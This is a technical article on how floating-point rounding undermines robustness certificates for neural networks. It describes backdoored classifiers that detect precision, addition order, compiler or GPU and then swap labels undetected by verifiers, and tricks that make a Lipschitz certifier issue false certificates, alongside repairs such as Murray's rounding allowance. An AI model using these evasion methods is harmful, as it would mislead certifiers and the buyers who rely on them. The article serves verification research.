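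The interval would be safe if the verifier used exactly the same order of operations and precision as the deployed network. Rounding to the nearest number never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up, so each computed result would stay inside its interval. But the verifier usually doesn't know the order, because the standard file formats don't record it. Many verifiers also rearrange the calculation for speed, for example by merging layers whose units are always active.

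A network needs only a few weights to detect differences in precision or order of addition. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives the formula 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ for detecting precision. In double precision it equals 1. Single precision has only 24 significant bits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and the formula equals 0. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision detects the order of addition, which can differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Adding the two 1s first gives 2⁵³ + 2, but adding them to 2⁵³ one at a time gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding.

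The detector's output then switches the network between classifying normally in one environment and swapping its classes in another. The trigger does not have to be in the image, so a buyer could get wrong answers on the same images that the agency certified. If the verifier works in double precision, its interval for the precision detector is [1, 1], so it does not check how the network behaves when the detector gives its other output.

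Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks of this type and found that all were vulnerable. Unlike MIPVerify's incorrect results about the ideal network, this failure would not be fixed by more careful arithmetic inside the verifier.

The random change to the weights should also disable the simplest precision detector, but only if the change is larger. In single precision, changing 2²⁴ by a billionth of its value has no effect, because the result rounds back to 2²⁴. A change of up to a millionth would leave the two large terms about ten apart on average, so the detector could no longer pick out the 1. The clean MNIST classifier also kept its accuracy with changes of that size.

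### Why covering every execution order is hard

One response is to make the certificate hold for every order in which the deployed network might add its numbers, but the number of possible orders grows rapidly with the number of terms. Adding three numbers in pairs can be done in three ways, adding ten in about 34 million, and adding twenty in about 8 × 10²¹. Each output of the second convolutional layer in the MNIST classifier with the backdoor is a sum of 256 products and a bias. Parallel hardware may group these terms differently from one run to the next, and each possible result is a possible input to the next layer.

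A verifier can't try every order of operations, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. Certifiers such as Murray's avoid trying every order by allowing for the largest rounding error the deployed network could make. It is hard to keep this allowance small enough to certify ordinary networks. The allowance should be large for a network that adds 1 to 2⁵³, because that network should not be certified.

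In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of additions. According to the announcement, no other verifier can bound the output of the networks that detect their environment. A full publication was in preparation, so it is unclear how well the two verifiers handle networks of useful size or how many ordinary images they can certify.

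### Triggers in compilers and graphics processors

Two other groups have shown that a supplier doesn't need numbers as extreme as 2⁵³. Chen and colleagues built networks whose backdoor appears only after compilation. They split a network at its first activation layer and design a trigger pattern that makes the values there unusually large. They then set a threshold in this layer so that, as far as possible, values exceed it only when the image contains the trigger and the network has been compiled. Finally, they train the later layers to give the attacker's chosen label when values exceed the threshold.

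Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while images without it got the same labels as before. This held for six networks and three unmodified commercial compilers. Chen and colleagues did not test robustness verifiers, but an agency that verified the original file would be checking a network without the backdoor.

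Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, used differences between graphics processors. They give the example of a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. The sum of the squared entries is exactly 1, but one Nvidia processor gives 0.99999994 and a newer one 0.99999905. Such differences rarely change the label in an ordinary network, so Möller and colleagues altered networks to make them matter for one chosen image:

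1. Train the network a little further so that the two highest scores for this image almost tie, while everything else stays nearly the same.
2. Reorder some weights, or flip five bits in them, and check whether two processors now disagree about the image. Try 256 such variants.
3. Return to the first step if none of them works, up to six times in total.

Tests of the attack covered three common ImageNet networks on five processor setups. For nearly every pair of setups, the attack worked on at least 94% of the chosen images, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The exception was one network on two setups that shared the same chip and produced bit-identical results. The attack could also make a single processor disagree with all the others, with success rates between 64% and 99%.

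This attack threatens anyone who tests a network on one machine and runs it on another, but it threatens certificates less, because the chosen image has to lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. A sound verifier would find a counterexample right next to the image and would not certify any useful radius. The networks that Szász and colleagues describe don't have this limitation, because their switch can reverse a large margin.

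One further training step on clean data removed most of these backdoors, with the attack still working in 6% of cases for one network and in less than 1% for the other two. Changing the batch size was an unreliable defence, and lowering the precision left between 10% and 25% of the backdoors working. Möller and colleagues therefore recommend changing the weights before deployment, much as Zombori and colleagues do.

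### Replies and possible repairs

Verifier developers do not seem to have published replies to these attacks, but two of them, Gagandeep Singh of DeepPoly and Kai Xiao of MIPVerify, commented on an early draft of Jia and Rinard's paper. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, still describes a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of most leading verifiers and their floating-point implementations.

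Jia and Rinard considered giving MIPVerify a solver that uses exact fractions. This would fix errors like the missing 1, but it would probably be very slow, and its results would hold only for deployed networks that also used exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of offered. A solver that rounds its bounds outwards would be faster, but its certificates would still depend on how the deployed network does its arithmetic. They suggested that developers of sound verifiers should at least state which implementations their results cover.

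Another approach is to verify the program instead of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes studies in which researchers write out the whole implementation, usually in C, and apply software verification methods to it. The code fixes the order and precision of every operation, so the proof can account for the actual rounding. The proof applies only to that code, and a compiler that reorders the additions would invalidate it.

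The last option is to design the network so that rounding errors can't affect it. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the values that pass between layers to multiples of one step size and the weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum is then a multiple of the product of the two steps. If the implementation's error is always less than half that product, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

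With both steps at 1/16, for example, every sum is a multiple of 1/256. Single precision can store all such multiples up to 65,536 exactly, so as long as the running totals stay below that limit, the additions need no rounding and their order doesn't matter. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same results on every machine that follows the format correctly. The drawback is that the network is coarser, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

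## Certificates that include the network's own rounding error

A certificate for a deployed network has to cover the network's rounding at every input within the radius, because an attacker may choose any of them. Murray does this for a fast method called Lipschitz-based certification by making the condition for a certificate stricter to allow for rounding. In single precision, this loses few certificates on most of the networks tested, but in half precision it loses all of them.

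### The Lipschitz check

Here, the margin over class j is the score of the network's chosen class minus the score of class j. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change. Between two inputs a distance d apart, it changes by at most L · d. The certifier runs the network once on the input x and certifies a radius ε, in L2 distance, if

margin over j > L · ε

for every other class j, each with its own L. If L is 4 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.2, so a margin of 1.5 is enough.

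The constant L depends only on the network's weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never move two values further apart, so they don't increase L. L is therefore the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the last layer's weights for the two classes. The program calculates L once per network, and after that each input takes milliseconds.

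This product is extremely large for ordinary deep networks, including those commonly used in smoothing, so the method needs networks trained to keep L small. Klas Leino and colleagues published such a training method in 2021, together with a certifier.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe three ways to make Leino's program issue false certificates in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. In one, they repeatedly halved the weights of an ordinary MNIST network's second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This leaves the network's function unchanged, but the program's estimate of L became far too small. The program reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

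The other two are simpler. An input whose scores are all equal lies on the boundary between classes, but the program certified it at every radius because it mishandled ties. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding made the program compute L as 0, so every input appeared robust at any distance.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no rounding, and the proof covers the code. On MNIST it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than Leino's program.

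Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their proof models a network that calculates with real numbers, and they leave floating-point execution to future work. The proof also covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

### Why a larger constant does not help

A floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant. For example, a unit that adds 8 to its input has L = 1 in exact arithmetic. In the toy 8-bit format, an input of 0.25 gives 8.25, which rounds to 8, while the next representable input, 0.265625, gives 8.5 after rounding. The input changes by 1/64 and the output by 1/2, which is 32 times as much. A finer grid of inputs would make the ratio higher, because the jump stays the same size however close the inputs are.

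Lipschitz certificates might still be safe in practice, because the constant usually overestimates how fast the margin falls and so may leave enough room for rounding. Murray tested this in single precision on the three networks from the Dafny experiments.

One search started from a test image, found a nearby point with a different label, and kept halving the line between them. It ended with a certified point on one side of the boundary and a counterexample on the other. Murray stopped the search after it had found 30 such pairs for each network. The certified radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision they were between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, and in double precision they were no more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

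A second search looked for failures that a user might encounter. For each test image certified at the network's standard radius, it looked for another 8-bit image within that radius with a different label, and found none. The exact-arithmetic certificates are probably fine for these networks, but only because the rounding errors happen to be small, which the certifier never checks.

Murray then modified an MNIST network to make the errors large. The modified network adds one million to every unit in the last hidden layer, and the biases of the output layer subtract the effect. These changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic. But neighbouring single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the output layer's sums pick up correspondingly large rounding errors, which remain in the scores after the biases subtract the large constant.

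| Network | Radius | Added constant | Certified test images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points. L does not depend on the biases, so the certifier issued nearly the same certificates as before. The Dafny proof doesn't strictly cover networks with biases, but the same reasoning applies to them in exact arithmetic. The check cannot detect biases in the millions, though anyone who looked at them would notice.

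### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray's solution keeps the exact network's L and bounds the rounding separately. Let E(x) be a limit on how far rounding can move the margin at x, and let E(ball) be a limit that holds at every input within ε of x. For any such input x′:

- The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus E(ball).
- The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus L · ε.
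- The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E(x).

The computed margin at x′ therefore stays above zero if

computed margin at x > L · ε + E(x) + E(ball).

Rounding error appears twice because L applies only to the exact network, so we have to switch from computed to exact values at x′ and back to computed values at x.

To find the two limits, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer:

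1. It bounds the length of the vector that enters the layer. For the first layer this is the length of x plus ε. Each layer multiplies the bound by its norm and adds the length of its bias vector.
2. It checks that no product or sum in the layer can exceed the largest number in the format. The usual error bounds fail if a result overflows.
3. It multiplies the error from earlier layers by roughly the layer's norm and adds the layer's own new rounding error.

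In a format with p significant bits, the rounding error of a sum of n products is at most (1 + 2⁻ᵖ)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for results very close to zero. This bound holds for any order of addition. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image in single precision, (1 + 2⁻ᵖ)ⁿ − 1 is about 0.00005.

The toy classifier from the section on computing the radius shows the effect with a sum of two terms. It returns B if u + 3v is at least 4.5 and A otherwise. Rounded interval arithmetic gave a radius of 1.375 around (0, 0), which is correct for the exact classifier. But the deployed classifier, which rounds to the toy format, returns B at a point 1.374 away. For ε = 1.375, the new check gives:

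- L is √10 ≈ 3.162, so L · ε ≈ 4.348.
- The program rounds once after multiplying by 3 and once after adding. Each rounding has a relative error of at most 1/32, so the factor is (33/32)² − 1 ≈ 0.0635.
- The absolute values of u and 3v add up to at most 4.348 within the radius, so E(ball) is 0.0635 × 4.348 ≈ 0.276.
- At (0, 0) every term is zero and there is nothing to round, so E(x) is 0.

The margin at (0, 0) is 4.5, which is less than 4.348 + 0.276 = 4.624, so the certifier issues no certificate. The largest radius that passes is 4.5 / (3.162 × 1.0635) ≈ 1.338, which excludes the counterexample. In single precision, the same allowance would shrink the exact radius of 1.423 by less than a millionth.

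The repaired certifier rejected every counterexample from both searches, and it certified nothing on the three modified networks at the standard radii. It should also reject the networks that detect their environment, because their huge numbers also inflate the rounding-error allowance.

### Bounding the norms from above

L and the allowance both depend on the norms of the weight matrices. If the program underestimates a norm, both can be too small and the certificate can be false.

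Leino's program estimates the norm of a weight matrix M by power iteration, the usual method. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, and then measures how much M lengthens the result. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, so the estimate approaches the norm. It approaches from below because M cannot stretch any vector by a factor greater than the norm.

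Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an alternative to power iteration. The method starts from the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then replaces M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is exactly the square of M's, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm to undo the squaring. Each repetition makes the largest stretch dominate the others more, so the bound tightens quickly.

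Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. With a starting vector of (1, 1), the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration happened to start from (0, 1), it would return 1 forever.

The attack with the halved weights exploited another weakness in Leino's version. After each step, the program divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers manageable, first adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are so small that the length is well below 10⁻⁹, the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate shrinks with it.

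To keep the numbers in Gram iteration manageable, Tobler and colleagues rescale the matrix at each step and truncate its entries to 16 decimal places, then add a bound on the truncation error to the result. With exact fractions, this took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray instead runs the matrix products in double precision, also bounds their rounding error, and keeps exact fractions for the rest. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms this way took 19.5 seconds, though on a newer laptop, and the results agreed with the exact method's to within a few parts in 10¹¹.

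Using the Frobenius norm without any iteration would be simpler and also safe, but on Murray's networks it is 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer. Multiplying the norms across layers would compound the excess and leave no certificates.

### What the allowance costs

Murray tested six networks in single precision: the three image networks, one for HIGGS (particle-physics measurements in two classes), and one for each of two versions of EMNIST (handwritten characters). The table gives the share of test inputs that each check certifies, whether or not the label is correct.

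| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowed for | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its certificates, but the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point, so the size of the network is not the reason. The length of the input vector relative to the radius matters more, because the allowance grows with the input's length while L · ε grows with the radius. This ratio is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the EMNIST network. The average allowance is slightly larger than the average L · ε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% as large on EMNIST.

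The loss also increases with network width. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 units to 1,024, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

The allowance is a worst case, and the real errors are usually far smaller. Before deployment, one can run the network on x a second time in double precision and measure how far the two runs differ at the last hidden layer. Adding a small worst-case bound for the double-precision run's own error gives a much tighter E(x). The second run also gives the actual lengths of the vectors between the layers. The certifier can add the most that a change of ε to the input could contribute to these lengths, then use the results in place of the worst-case lengths to tighten E(ball). The certificate still covers every input within the radius. The tighter bounds recover about half of the loss on CIFAR-10 and four fifths on HIGGS.

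In half precision, the certifier certified nothing on any network. The error factor is about 0.47 for a sum of 784 products and about 3.5 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, so the rounding error could in theory be several times larger than the sum. This bound is probably much too pessimistic. The half-precision counterexamples had radii of at most about 0.009, far below the standard radii. Many accelerators also add half-precision products in single precision, which rounds much less, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

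### Comparison with GPUPoly

Some verifiers accounted for floating-point arithmetic well before this. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented one called DeepZ, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented another called DeepPoly. DeepPoly gives every unit a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the units before it, and traces these bounds back to the input. To cover rounding, it replaces each coefficient with an interval and rounds the interval's limits outwards.

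GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reports that it handles networks of up to about a million units, including convolutional and residual ones. GPUPoly also widens each product by one floating-point step in both directions to allow for the deployed network's rounding. According to Murray, its developers say that the certificates hold for any order of addition. That claim would need its own proof, because an interval computed using one order can exclude the result of another, as the sum of 8, 0.25 and 0.25 showed.

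Murray compared the two on the five image networks. The table shows the share of test images that each certifies and the network classifies correctly.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
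| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

GPUPoly's single-precision mode also does its own calculations in single precision, and the rounding in them ruins most of the certificates. Murray therefore modified it to calculate in double precision and allow only for the network's single-precision rounding. This version does not fully allow for the rounding of additions, so it is not sound for single precision, and its figures are too favorable. GPUPoly also had an easier task, because it works with L∞ distance and Murray gave it a region that fits entirely inside the L2 one.

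However, the networks favour Murray's method because they were trained to keep L small. On an ordinarily trained network, the Lipschitz check would probably give no useful certificate, whereas GPUPoly might still certify some inputs. The comparison is therefore fairly clear evidence that GPUPoly's allowance for rounding hurts its performance a lot on these networks, but weaker evidence about which verifier is better in general.

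The two methods lose different numbers of certificates to rounding because they add their allowances at different points. Murray's certifier subtracts one total from the final margin, while GPUPoly widens every product in its analysis, and the widening accumulates through the layers. In double precision, however, neither method loses any certificates to rounding. Murray's certifier was also more than ten times faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the modified GPUPoly on a data-centre graphics processor.

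### Solvers and program verifiers

FMIPVerify encodes the network and its rounding as a mixed-integer program. Its published tests use networks at most about a tenth the size of Murray's, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

Running a program verifier on a C version of the network can find errors that an analysis in exact arithmetic misses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), a common replacement for sigmoid (S-shaped) functions that take more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

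The same paper tested eight program verifiers on 912 tasks with known correct answers. The largest networks had about 170,000 parameters, fewer than Murray's smallest. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer on 11% of the tasks, gave a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. This approach is currently of little use for certifying image classifiers.

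### What the proof covers

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, including the condition for a certificate, the overflow test and the norm calculation. The proofs assume ten standard facts about matrix norms. The certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and no proof connects it to the theory. Tobler and colleagues verified their program, but their theory leaves out the network's rounding.

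Murray used generative AI throughout, for both the proofs and the Python code. This matters little for the theorems, because Rocq checks every step and Murray audited the definitions and assumptions. The Python code has been checked only by tests and a careful audit. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny certifier's outputs on the three image networks, but the parts that handle rounding have no comparable reference, so the code could still contain a bug like the one in Leino's program.

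The theory also assumes that the machine rounds the result of each operation to the nearest floating-point number and preserves numbers very close to zero. TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, replaces such numbers with zero in single precision, so Murray ran the networks in NumPy instead. An appendix extends the theory to allow this replacement, with slightly larger error terms but without a machine-checked proof. The theory does not cover fused operations or the special arithmetic units of many accelerators, so a certificate from this program does not yet apply to a product that uses them.
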